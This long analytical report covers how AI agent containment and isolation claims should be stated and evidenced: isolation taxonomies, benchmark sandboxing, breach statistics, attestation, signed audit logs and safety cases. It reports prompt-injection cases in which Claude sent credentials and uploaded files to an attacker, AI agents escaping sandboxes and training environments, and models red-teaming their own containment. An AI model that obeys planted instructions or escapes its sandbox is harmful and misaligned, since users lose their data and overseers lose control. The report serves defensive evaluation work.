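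In a July 2026 survey, Jing and colleagues name five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. They classify each paper by the boundary where isolation first fails. In the hostile web page case, the failure begins at the boundary between agent and tool, because the reader agent treats text returned by a tool as an instruction. The failure then crosses from agent to agent and leads to a real email at the boundary between agent and execution.

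This is the best of these schemes for tracing an attack, and it sets a clear standard for the agent-to-agent boundary: a message should make a limited contribution to another agent's work and not steer that agent unchecked. But its categories sort research by where things go wrong, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether one product's boundary is harder to cross than another's.

| Scheme | What it distinguishes | Boundaries between agents |
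|---|---|---|
| NIST's SC-39, SC-49 and SC-50 | Processes, and domains the operator names | Covered if the operator makes each agent a domain |
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | Seven layers around one agent | No layer of their own |
| AISI | Tooling, host and network | Not among the three axes |
| FINOS | Runtimes, data, messages and shared resources | Covered, mostly by type of agent |
| Jing and colleagues | Five places where isolation can fail | Covered as one of the five |

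### One scale or several

A single level is short enough to fit in a contract or a headline, and an authority can set a minimum, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does when it recommends a hypervisor boundary. It also prevents a vendor from advertising only the best three of seven separate scores.

Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the difficulty of grading isolation on a single scale. For "isolation strength", it rates Anthropic's lightweight sandbox, which uses operating-system limits, "Good", and rates both gVisor and VMs "Excellent (with correct setup)". It lists containers as "Setup dependent", which is accurate but isn't a grade. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy puts gVisor level with kernel filters and a step below microVMs. Both rankings are defensible because gVisor shields the host's kernel much as a VM does, but does so in ordinary software.

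In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) meets the same difficulty with Seatbelt, which restricts programs on Apple's computers. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs, but argues that ranking Seatbelt against a microVM depends on the threat model and would need a separate study. Prasakis also distinguishes the boundary that protects the host from the one that protects data and outside systems. An agent that cannot touch the user's computer may still be able to attack other people's computers.

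The larger objection to one scale is that any formula for reducing a profile to a single number hides something. For the coder, the average strength is about 2.1 in the microVM with an open network and about 1.4 in the plain container, counting the missing layer as zero. That improvement doesn't help a user whose files leave through the network. The minimum is zero for all three of the coder's arrangements, because none of them controls individual actions, so it doesn't distinguish a good design from a bad one.

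Several scales therefore describe a system better than a single scale does, even if a buyer sets its minimum on only one of them. The description can still fit on one line: "MicroVM, open network, model key inside" is more informative than a grade of 4. For the assistant, the line should also name what the agents share, because two agents in excellent microVMs that share one mail credential are poorly separated where it matters most to the user.

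## What should a containment claim state?

A line such as "MicroVM, open network, model key inside" describes how someone built a sandbox. A containment claim goes further and promises a result, for example that the coder can't obtain the user's mail. The promise always has conditions, whether or not the operator writes them down:

(C and B and not V) ⇒ P, for every attacker in T

P is the property the operator promises to protect, and T is the set of attackers the promise covers. C is the system's configuration, B means that every part of the trusted computing base works correctly, and V is any event that ends the promise. The claim "Our agents are isolated" specifies none of these five.

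### Ten fields

Security engineers, vendors and researchers already publish most of what a reader needs, but rarely in one place. The ten fields below come from that practice and are not an adopted standard.

| Field | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | The data, credential or service, and whether the claim covers its confidentiality, integrity or availability | A boundary can protect one of these and expose the others |
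| Attacker | Who or what might attack, and what they can already do | Limits that stop a careless coder may not stop a hostile package |
| Isolation level at each boundary | The mechanism between agents, between agent and host, and between agent and network | The three often differ |
| Trusted computing base | Every component that must work, including those the operator wrote | A failure in any of them can break the promise |
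| Permitted channels | Allowed messages, files and destinations, and what they may carry | An attack through them leaves the boundary intact |
| Shared resources | Kernel, processor, caches, model server, accounts, package stores | Agents can affect one another through them |
| Configuration and date | Versions, settings and the day they applied | Products and defaults change |
| Tests | What someone tried, from where, and what happened | Readers can then tell evidence from design |
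| Exclusions | Attacks and failures outside the claim | Silence looks like coverage |
| Voiding events | Changes after which nobody should rely on the claim | A true claim can become false overnight |

Anthropic's account of its own products supports including several of these fields. In a February 2026 exercise run by one of its researchers, an employee received a plausible email and gave the prompt it contained to Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. A claim about hostile web pages would not have covered this attack, because the instructions came from the user.

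A containment claim should state the trusted computing base in its own field, because protections that look equal on a list can depend on very different components. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, has six main isolation mechanisms around its VM. Two work outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if an agent gained administrator rights inside the VM. The guest enforces the other four, and a claim that mentioned only "six layers" would be accurate but omit that dependence.

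Anthropic also reports that established components such as hypervisors and gVisor held up, while a proxy it wrote for Cowork failed. The proxy let the agent contact Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key, and Claude used them to upload other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the uploads because it checked only the destination. The permitted-channels field should therefore describe what an agent can do at each approved address. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, also distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do once there.

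A containment claim should include a date because a product's design can change while its name stays the same. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the VM. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, because the product was unusable when the VM failed to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still controls which files and network the code can reach. That is reasonable, but "Cowork runs in a VM" became less accurate after the change. Anthropic had also considered it a strength of the first design that no outside process could grant exceptions. Readers could tell from a dated claim whether the later design keeps that property.

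### Requirements in standards and law

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, already requires vendors to write a similar statement, called a security target. It identifies the exact product and version, the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the functions that counter the threats. This covers much of the table, but only for a single product, while the operator of the three-agent assistant combines a model, a supervisor, a sandbox and a mail service from different suppliers.

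The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers cybersecurity measures. This documentation is mainly for regulators, and the Act's list of what it must include has no separate entry for boundaries between agents. Other laws, contracts and sector rules may require more of some operators.

Public reporting on agents has few settled formats. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) list existing kinds of documentation, including the model cards and system cards that developers use to describe a model or a whole system. They found nothing for agents comparable to the index's own agent cards. They also suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers may need to require a fixed structure.

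### DreamBench-SWE claims file isolation only

Some research papers state their limits more carefully than most products do. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, August 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether coding agents make good use of what they learned in earlier sessions. Each final task depends on a detail, such as an arbitrary marker, that appears only in those sessions. An agent that can open the hidden tests or reference solutions can pass without remembering anything.

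An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task folder, and that the program judging their memories could run from the folder that held the answers. Singh discarded that run's results as positive evidence and moved both agents and judges into containers.

The new claim is that the scored material is absent from the containers' file systems. An agent's container includes its own task folder and a read-only copy of the login files it needs to call the model. If the container isn't available, the run fails instead of continuing without it. Singh explicitly does not claim network isolation, because the agents need a connection to a hosted model. The prompt prohibits other network calls, but an agent can ignore it.

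Three tests back the file claim, and all three passed. They checked that an agent's container had no access to the answers, that neither agents nor judges could read a planted file, and that agents and judges still worked. The third test is easy to forget, but it is needed because a container that fails to start can't read the planted file either.

A separate scanner flagged some results as possibly contaminated. Singh traced the flags he inspected to short strings that also appeared in material the agents were allowed to see. The paper therefore reports finding no evidence that agents read the hidden files, but does not claim zero contamination.

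The paper also says the risk would return if someone exposed an extra folder to the container for debugging or ran an agent outside it. Publication may have the same effect. Singh has released the benchmark's task records, which the containers hide, so an agent with open network access could in principle download some of them in a later run, even if the file boundary still held.

An ordinary container enforces all this, so the claim wouldn't hold against an agent that attacks the kernel. It suits a benchmark where the main risk is that an agent looks around for answers.

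### RecreationWorld makes a different claim for each platform

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a September paper from Alibaba, has a similar problem on five platforms. An agent receives a running application and must build a copy of it. The agent could cheat by reading the original's code on the same machine or downloading it. The main text describes the machines as "task-isolated", and an appendix explains what that means on each platform.

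| Platform | Limits on the agent's network access | Stated condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Rules tied to the agent's user account allow only local traffic and the model service | An agent that gains higher privileges falls outside the guarantee |
| macOS | A firewall blocks everything except local traffic, the model proxy, name lookups and a control connection | The run stops if the firewall policy fails to install |
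| Windows | A firewall blocks outgoing traffic, with exceptions for the model service and, if needed, name lookups | The run is invalid if the original settings don't return afterwards |
| Android | Offline build packages, no real secrets in the agent's environment, a local relay to the model | The measures "do not establish hard network isolation" |
| Web | A network environment with no route out, plus relays to the model and the reference site | A browser necessarily receives the site's code |

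Before each run, a probe using the agent's account checks that protected folders are unreadable and that the agent's own folder is writable. If the probe fails, the team records an infrastructure failure and doesn't score the model. Testing from the agent's account is better than testing as an administrator, whose different permissions could hide the fact that the agent has too much access or too little.

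The Android entry reports a second gap. The host deletes its copy of the original application, but the agent might still recover the installed copy through the emulator.

A claim about the whole benchmark can be no stronger than the claim for Android, which supplies 50 of the 250 tasks. All ten models scored higher on Android than on Ubuntu. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, averaged 64% on Android and 53% on Ubuntu. The applications and tests differ, so the higher Android scores aren't evidence of cheating, but the Android controls alone can't rule it out. According to the paper, none of its controls show whether a public application's code was in a model's training data.

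The term "task-isolated" specifies almost none of the ten fields, most of which are in the appendix. Anyone who quotes only the main text will therefore unintentionally overstate the claim.

### Quine's disclaimer has a narrow scope

Ke disclaims a complete security guarantee only for Quine's separation of the task from the material. In the same section, Ke lists container escapes among the things that kernel enforcement bounds, without a similar caution.

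That claim goes too far, because many container escapes exploit the kernel. A supportable version would be that the kernel enforces the limits the operator has configured, as long as the agent finds no usable kernel bug. A disclaimer should appear next to a document's strongest claim, but here it appears next to one of the more modest ones.

### Four common overstatements

Containment claims often use the word "isolated" without specifying what is isolated from what. OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated" was fair for direct network access but wrong for contact between agents. A more useful sentence of similar length would have been "Each run has its own container, and all runs share a package server that can reach the internet."

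"Sandboxed" can mean logical separation, even in careful writing. Staufer and colleagues say HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, have "a natural sandbox" because they mostly act on internal databases and tools. They also say that tool permissions and user roles constrain the agents' behaviour. A buyer who read "restricted to these tools by the application" instead of "sandbox" would know that a bug in the application could remove the restriction.

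"Cannot" is the hardest word to justify in a containment claim. It is justified when the design leaves no path for escape, as when a machine has no network hardware, and the claim names what must work for that to remain true. If the only evidence is that nobody saw an escape, the claim should say "did not in our tests", and the strength of that evidence depends on the number and quality of the tests. Docker writes that a sandbox VM "cannot access host processes, files, or resources outside its defined boundaries". Those boundaries can include the user's project folder, so the claim does not rule out access to files there. It also holds only if the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw.

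The last overstatement applies a vendor's guarantee to a whole system. Docker's page describes five layers that "protect your host" and covers only sandboxes on the user's own computer. A company that runs all three agents in one such sandbox can cite the page as evidence that the laptop is protected, but not that the mailer is protected from the coder or that the company's own cloud service is secure.

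Evidence doesn't transfer between products of the same type either. Docker says its sandboxes run their microVMs with a custom program instead of Firecracker, so measurements of Firecracker's start-up time and memory use don't apply to them. The Trail of Bits test, in which a model failed to escape from Firecracker, is also weak evidence that Docker's program is secure.

### Rewriting "fully isolated" for the assistant

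Suppose the assistant's operator has written, "Our agents run in fully isolated environments." The two statements below replace that sentence, the first for a system with only logical separation and the second for one with a microVM per agent. The versions, dates and test results are invented.

**With logical separation:**

> On October 1, 2026, our reader, coder and mailer ran inside one program, version 2.3 of our supervisor, on one computer. The supervisor keeps their contexts, memories and tools apart. It protects the confidentiality of the user's mail against mix-ups by not passing the mail to the reader or the coder and by letting only the mailer use the mail tool. The claim covers only what the supervisor passes on. The coder's programs run with the supervisor's own permissions and can read or change anything it holds, including the mail credential, so we make no claim against hostile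 code or against hostile text that leads the coder to write such code. Nothing separates the agents from the computer or the internet, and one agent can stall the others. We rely on the supervisor, its memory store, the operating system, the hardware and the model provider. The reader can send text to the coder, and the coder can send text and files to the mailer. The supervisor doesn't check the contents. The agents share a user account, a disk, a network connection and a model account. We made 300 requests in which one agent asked for another's memories or tools, and the supervisor refused them all. We did not test attacks. The claim ends if we change the supervisor, its permission table or its memory store, or if a second person starts using the system.

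**With a microVM per agent:**

> On October 5, 2026, our reader, coder and mailer each ran in a separate Firecracker microVM on one computer. The supervisor and a small program that holds the mail credential ran on the host. This setup prevents anyone who publishes a web page or a software package from reading the credential or the mailer's memory directly, even if they take over the reader's or the coder's VM. The hypervisor separates the agents from each other and from the host, and rules on the host control the network. All three agents can use a relay to the language model. Otherwise, the reader can contact any website, the coder can contact nothing, and the mailer can contact only the credential program. We rely on the processor and its firmware, the host's kernel, Firecracker, the network rules, the supervisor, the relay, the credential program and the model provider. The reader can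 send the coder a table of dates and prices, and the coder can send the mailer one image. The credential program sends mail only to people the user named before the task began. The agents share the host's kernel, processor, memory and disk, and one model account. Using administrator rights inside each VM, we tried 120 times to reach another VM, a host service or a forbidden address, and every attempt failed. We did not try to break through the hypervisor. The claim does not cover unknown flaws in the components we rely on, processor side channels, deliberate crashes, physical access, false prices from a web page, or private text that the mailer sends to an approved recipient. It ends if we apply a relevant security fix more than seven days late, add a shared folder or package server, store one VM's login key in another, or change the mail rules.

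The first statement is accurate but weak. It cannot cover hostile web pages, because such a page could influence the reader, then the coder, and finally the code that runs beside the credential. An operator who wants to make a stronger claim has a good reason to run the coder's programs away from the credential.

The second statement is the stronger claim, even though it lists more components that must work, because it covers deliberate attackers as well as accidents. It doesn't guarantee that the chart is correct or that the mailer won't disclose too much to Ana, because both depend on the contents of permitted messages.

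Both statements are too long for a product page. The page could show just their opening paragraphs and link to the rest, as long as each short version keeps the most important exclusion. That exclusion is hostile code for logical separation and probably the untested hypervisor for the microVMs.

### How often developers disclose isolation

Staufer and colleagues searched public information, up to December 31, 2025, on 30 widely used agents. They found documentation of a sandbox or VM for 9, mostly developer tools and browser agents. For 7 of the 13 business automation agents, they found descriptions of optional guardrails but no sandbox or other containment.

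Isolation was one of eight safety topics. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 resulting entries.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow | 13 | 66% |

Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics. Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents had information on only one.

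The researchers counted published information and did not test the agents, so an agent outside the nine may have excellent isolation that its developer never described. A page that mentions a sandbox also counts as documentation, even if it doesn't specify a boundary. Very few of the nine would necessarily provide all ten fields, and the index doesn't record isolation between agents as a separate item.

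The team contacted every developer and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% responded in some form, and only four provided substantive comments.

Vendors publish certificates more often than they explain their containment. HubSpot, for example, lists several compliance certifications and names a company that tested its system for weaknesses, but doesn't publish the test's method or results. The test may have been thorough, but customers can't tell which boundary it covered.

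System cards supply only some of the missing information. The index found agent-specific cards for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of most other agents rely on documents about the underlying model, which can't describe a sandbox that another company built around it.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls basic safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". This is a press office's summary of its own researchers' work. The count of empty entries supports the claim that disclosure is lagging, but it doesn't show how dangerous the undocumented agents are.

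Some disclosure has improved since the index closed. Willison (2026) complained in May that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic's article as an exception. Anthropic named the mechanism for each of three products, explained which folders each can reach and where Cowork keeps credentials, and described failures as well as successes. It also released the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can inspect it. However, one good article doesn't establish a norm, and Anthropic itself calls for shared disclosure norms.

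### Does detail help attackers?

An operator might object, with some reason, that publishing all this helps attackers. The first real escape in the Trail of Bits test relied on missing updates, and an attacker could have used a public list of every component's exact version to decide which flaws to try first.

Agents may also read containment claims. The agents in OpenAI's test formed their theory about the scorer partly from the test's published description. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

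Secrecy about the general design protects very little. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and security engineers apply the same rule to most systems. An agent inside a microVM can often work out where it is by looking at its devices, and much of the software is open source. Operators should replace a container if its security depends on nobody knowing that it is one.

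Publishing in layers is sensible because some details help readers a great deal and attackers hardly at all, while others mainly help attackers.

| Field | For the public | For auditors under a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation level | "Each agent has its own microVM" | Product, version and full settings |
| Trusted computing base | The main components, including in-house ones | Exact versions and any missing fixes |
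| Permitted channels | The kinds of message and destination | The rules themselves, with internal addresses |
| Tests | What the tests covered, when, and the overall result | Methods, logs and unresolved findings |
| Exclusions and voiding events | In full | In full |

Exclusions belong in the public layer even though they point to weak spots. An attacker who reads "We did not test the hypervisor" does not learn how to defeat it, and a customer knows not to rely on protection that may not exist. An operator that knows of a specific unfixed flaw can instead tell auditors at once and the public after the fix, as Anthropic did with the failure of Cowork's proxy.

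Layers also give operators a new way to mislead the public, who can't compare the short statement with the full one. An auditor should be free to say publicly whether the short statement fairly represents the full one and whether the operator withheld anything important. METR's report on OpenAI's agents is a partial example, because it notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

Operators can also make the confidential version harder to rewrite after an incident by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an auditor can later use it to check that the document is the one the operator held when it published the hash. Singh fixed the plan for DreamBench-SWE's main study before the run and published a hash of it.

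## What evidence supports a containment claim?

In the hypothetical microVM statement for the assistant, the operator reports 120 failed attempts to cross a boundary. Those attempts support part of the claim, but they don't show that the same software was running the next day or that a more skilled attacker would also have failed.

### Configuration checks and planted files

A configuration check compares a system's actual settings with the ones its operator describes. For the coder, a short program inside the VM could list the network devices and confirm that there are none. Such checks are quick enough to run before every job, but they find only the gaps that someone thought to look for.

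On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from its training environment and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the model had failed to reach search engines directly, but a misconfigured DNS service was forwarding lookups to the outside. A check that only tried to open a web page would therefore have missed this route. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Operators should test the automatic stop by triggering it, because confirming that it is switched on is weak evidence that it works.

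An operator can check a boundary more directly by planting a test file. The operator puts a long random string where an agent shouldn't be able to read it, lets the agent work, and searches everything the agent produces for the string. DreamBench-SWE's file-access tests used a planted file similarly. With several agents, the operator can put a different string in each agent's memory and folder, so that a leaked string also shows where it came from.

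Finding the string shows that there has been a leak, but not finding it doesn't show that containment works, because the agent may never have looked for the string, or may have read it and passed it on in another form. The search also can't detect information that leaks through timing.

### Adversarial testing

In an adversarial test, a person or a model actively tries to break the boundary. One successful attack disproves the claim for the version tested. How much a failed attack supports the claim depends on the attacker's skill, time, starting access and knowledge of the system.

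OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its containment. Diario TI reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and received its code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and exchanging information with other agents. They found covert channels, ways out of virtual machines, and a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program that other companies' software also uses.

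This was a demanding test, since few outside attackers start with the source code. It also exposed serious gaps in OpenAI's earlier defences. Fixing them produces a new version, and failed attacks on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Outside evaluators warned that they had not verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

### How much do failed attacks show?

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a breach, and no trial affects another. The probability of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

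(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five trials without a breach give an upper bound of 45% on the breach rate, 50 give 5.8%, and 300 give 1%. When the number of trials, n, is above about 30, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. Five clean trials are too few to rule out a 45% breach rate, but they don't suggest that 45% of attacks succeed.

The formula would give a bound of 2.5% for the assistant's 120 attempts if each were a fresh try by the kind of attacker named in the claim. It doesn't apply if they were scripted requests that one firewall rule refused, because those are closer to a single trial repeated 120 times.

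The bound also holds only for the model, tools, settings and time limit tested. A stronger model has a different p, which the old trials didn't measure. On SandboxEscapeBench, for example, a newer model solved tasks that the first models had failed.

A longer run changes p as well. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping in one hour and its chances never improve, ten hours give it

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

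Real agents can learn from failed attempts, so their chances of escaping may rise faster than this. The model in the Trail of Bits test needed about 12 hours for its second real escape, and a one-hour test might have recorded nothing. An operator who changes the model or lets it run longer therefore needs new trials.

### From one agent to 1,200

A small risk per agent becomes a large one when there are many agents. If N independent agents each have probability p of breaking out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

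1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1% and there are 1,200 agents, roughly the number METR counted on the main message board in OpenAI's test, this comes to about 70%.

Combining the two formulas shows how many trials a large deployment needs. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one breach among N agents is

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

If 1,200 agents each have the same, independent chance of breaching containment, 300 single-agent trials without a breach leave a 95% upper confidence bound of over 99.99% on the chance that at least one agent will breach it. Those trials therefore rule out almost nothing. With 3,000 trials, the bound is still 70%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 70,000 trials, which few operators could run if each one lasts hours.

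These figures assume that the agents are independent, which isn't true if they share discoveries. Suppose a breach requires two separate findings, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 0.01% chance of making both, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 11%. If the agents can post what they find, one agent can supply the first finding and another the second, and the chance that the group has both rises to over 99.99%. Something similar happened in July, when one agent posted exposed Hugging Face credentials and others used them.

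Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. If the 0.1% is the chance that the shared sandbox has a flaw every agent would find, adding agents doesn't raise the chance of a breach, though all 1,200 would escape if the flaw exists.

An operator who plans to run agents in groups should test them in groups, with the same package servers and message channels. Each group run counts as one trial, however many agents it contains. If 1,200 connected agents complete one run without a containment failure, the upper bound on the failure rate per run is still 95%, at 95% confidence.

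### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input a program might receive, which no number of tests can do. The best-known example in isolation is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can also run virtual machines. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research institute NICTA completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that a suitably configured seL4 lets information pass between separated programs only along permitted routes, a form of the non-interference that Rushby defined.

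Both results depend on the processor matching the proof's model of it, on the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code being correct, and on hardware devices being unable to write to arbitrary memory. The 2009 proof also depended on the compiler being correct, though later work removed that assumption for some processors. The 2013 proof doesn't cover timing channels, such as leaks through the processor's caches.

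An operator could run the reader, the coder and the mailer in separate virtual machines on seL4. The proof would cover the kernel in the configurations it applies to. It wouldn't cover the Linux system inside each VM, the supervisor or the program that holds the mail credential. Like Rushby's definition, the proof doesn't restrict what permitted messages contain.

Proof is most useful for small components whose job is easy to specify. Nobody has such a specification for "a harmless email", and Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible.

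### Attestation

A test or proof applies to a particular version of the software, and a customer may doubt that the operator's machine is running that version. Attestation lets the customer check which software the machine started.

1. When the machine starts, a small built-in program computes a cryptographic hash of the next component before running it. That component does the same for the one after it.
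2. A security chip adds each component's hash h to a register r by replacing r with H(r ‖ h), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to the register but can't choose its value, so the final value depends on every component and their order.
3. The verifier, here the customer, sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that it never releases.
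5. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. The random number rules out an old report. The verifier then compares the register's value with the value that the approved software should produce.

For a confidential VM, the processor measures the VM's initial contents instead.

An attestation match shows that genuine hardware started the expected software, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key or subverted the built-in program. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. A host running the version of QEMU that the model broke out of in the Trail of Bits test could have passed attestation every time if the customer had approved that version.

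As with Airlock, a match doesn't show that the software is still uncompromised, because the register keeps its value even if the coder takes over the kernel an hour after start-up.

The measurement may also leave out important settings. If the supervisor loads its list of approved websites after the measured start-up, the operator can change the list without changing the register. The customer also has to know that the attested machine is the one running the agents. One way to check this is to include the machine's public encryption key in the signed report and accept only connections that use that key.

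### Audit logs

Attestation describes how a machine started, and an audit log covers what happened afterwards. Investigators can use logs to reconstruct a breach, and developers can use them to test new defences. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

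This test is useful evidence that the new monitor would catch that attack. But OpenAI ran it itself, on an incident its staff already understood well, and different agents might leave different traces. An alert also has to lead to a stop, and in September that took two and a half hours.

A log is incomplete if an action can happen without creating an entry, and an empty log looks the same whether nothing happened or nothing was recorded. A log is also only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can write to it. Write-once storage prevents later changes, but it doesn't prevent false entries.

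### Signed decisions in Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, an open-source system from October 2026, is meant to let outsiders check part of a log. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) explains that each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a few channels that a program on the host controls. For each outgoing connection, that program requests a decision from a signer, a separate program with its own signing key.

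Suppose the coder requests a package from an approved site. The request goes to a proxy on the host, which looks up the site's address and refuses the request if the address belongs to a private network or an internal cloud service. The signer then applies its own rules and signs the decision before the proxy connects. If the site isn't on the operator's list, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Box makes similar records when the operator starts a command in the VM, when the proxy uses a credential for the agent, and when someone copies the agent's changes into the user's project.

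Within a job, a chain of hashes links the records, so deleting or altering one breaks the chain. The signer also signs a checkpoint, a summary of its whole log up to that point. At the end, the operator exports the records and the information needed to check them. A third party can then verify offline that the signatures are valid, the chain has no gaps, and its first and last records belong to the log summarized by the checkpoint. In Ghosh's demonstration, this check passed for 102 records, including 39 decisions about connections.

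A successful signature check shows that nobody changed the records after they were signed. Whether the records were true when signed depends on who could use the signer's key.

| Where the signer runs | Who could still forge a record |
|---|---|
| Under the same user account as Box | Any program under that account, though not the agent in its VM |
| Under its own account on the same computer | An administrator, or anyone who controls that account |
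| The same, with a witness on another computer | Much the same people, but the witness would catch changes to anything it had already countersigned |

All the records Ghosh reports come from the weakest arrangement, in the top row.

The third party also can't tell from the records alone whether traffic had another way out. Ghosh acknowledges that the records cover every connection only because the VM has no other exit, and that in the weakest arrangement the records can't prove the job ran in such a VM. Attestation of the host could help by identifying the software that started on it.

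Even a complete record mainly covers where the agent connected, and much less of what it sent. If the mailer ran in Box, the record could show that the mailer used its credential at the mail provider, but not who received the email. Commands the agent starts inside the VM appear only if they use one of the controlled channels.

On October 26, Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which included a blocked credential leak and a refused connection to an internal cloud address. These attacks were scripted, and Ghosh reports no study in which a capable agent tried to get out. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have let a real credential go to the wrong site while the record named only the approved one, and that false record would have passed verification.

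### Safety cases

Each of these kinds of evidence supports only part of a containment claim, so an operator has to explain how they support the claim together. A safety case does this. The UK AI Security Institute defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and Anthropic adopts this definition. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic says a full case for an AI system could run to hundreds of pages.

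For the assistant, the claim might be that an attacker who takes over the coder's VM can't read the mail credential. The argument breaks this claim into steps.

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The credential never enters the coder's VM | A planted string in place of the credential, and a search of the VM | A later change could copy it there |
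| The coder can't read the host's memory or files | Attacks on the hypervisor by a capable model | An unknown flaw |
| The credential program never reveals the credential | Code review and hostile requests | An untested request |
| The host started the versions that the operator tested | Attestation | An attacker could have taken over the host since |

The claim may fail if any step fails, however strong the evidence for the other steps. The operator in the invented statement never tried to break through the hypervisor, so only the design would support that step. A reader could easily miss that gap in a general list of safeguards.

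### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal doesn't cover deployed models.

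Its containment part recommends investing heavily in the sandboxes and the infrastructure that hosts them. It says developers should first analyse whether the test is safe, then repeatedly attack both using copies of the model saved during training. They should also attack every service the model could reach, such as a cache of web pages. OpenAI separately recommends keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage.

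Earlier results no longer hold for a stronger model, so using saved copies from the current run is sensible, though the model keeps changing after each copy. Testing every reachable service would have drawn attention to the package server that OpenAI's agents used in July. These are good practices, but a safety case also needs a specific claim, such as "no agent in this run can reach the internet", and a stated level of evidence at which training may start.

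In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the proposal a good aspirational list and far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about relying on a list of risks. This is a fair concern for containment, because the route out is often one nobody had listed.

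OpenAI has since reported adopting much of the containment part. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the company now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and continuously has teams of its strongest models attack the system. The attacks include attempts to communicate with agents that the attacking models are supposed to be isolated from, so they test boundaries between agents as well as the outer boundary. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

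These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its process. To judge a particular training run, an outsider would need the argument and evidence for that run, including any exceptions. For example, Diario TI reports that the training system isn't completely cut off from outside networks, because staff need some connections to operate and monitor it. A safety case would have to list those connections and explain why an agent can't use them.

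On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the first threshold would concern how reliably developers can monitor a model's behaviour, not how well they can contain it.
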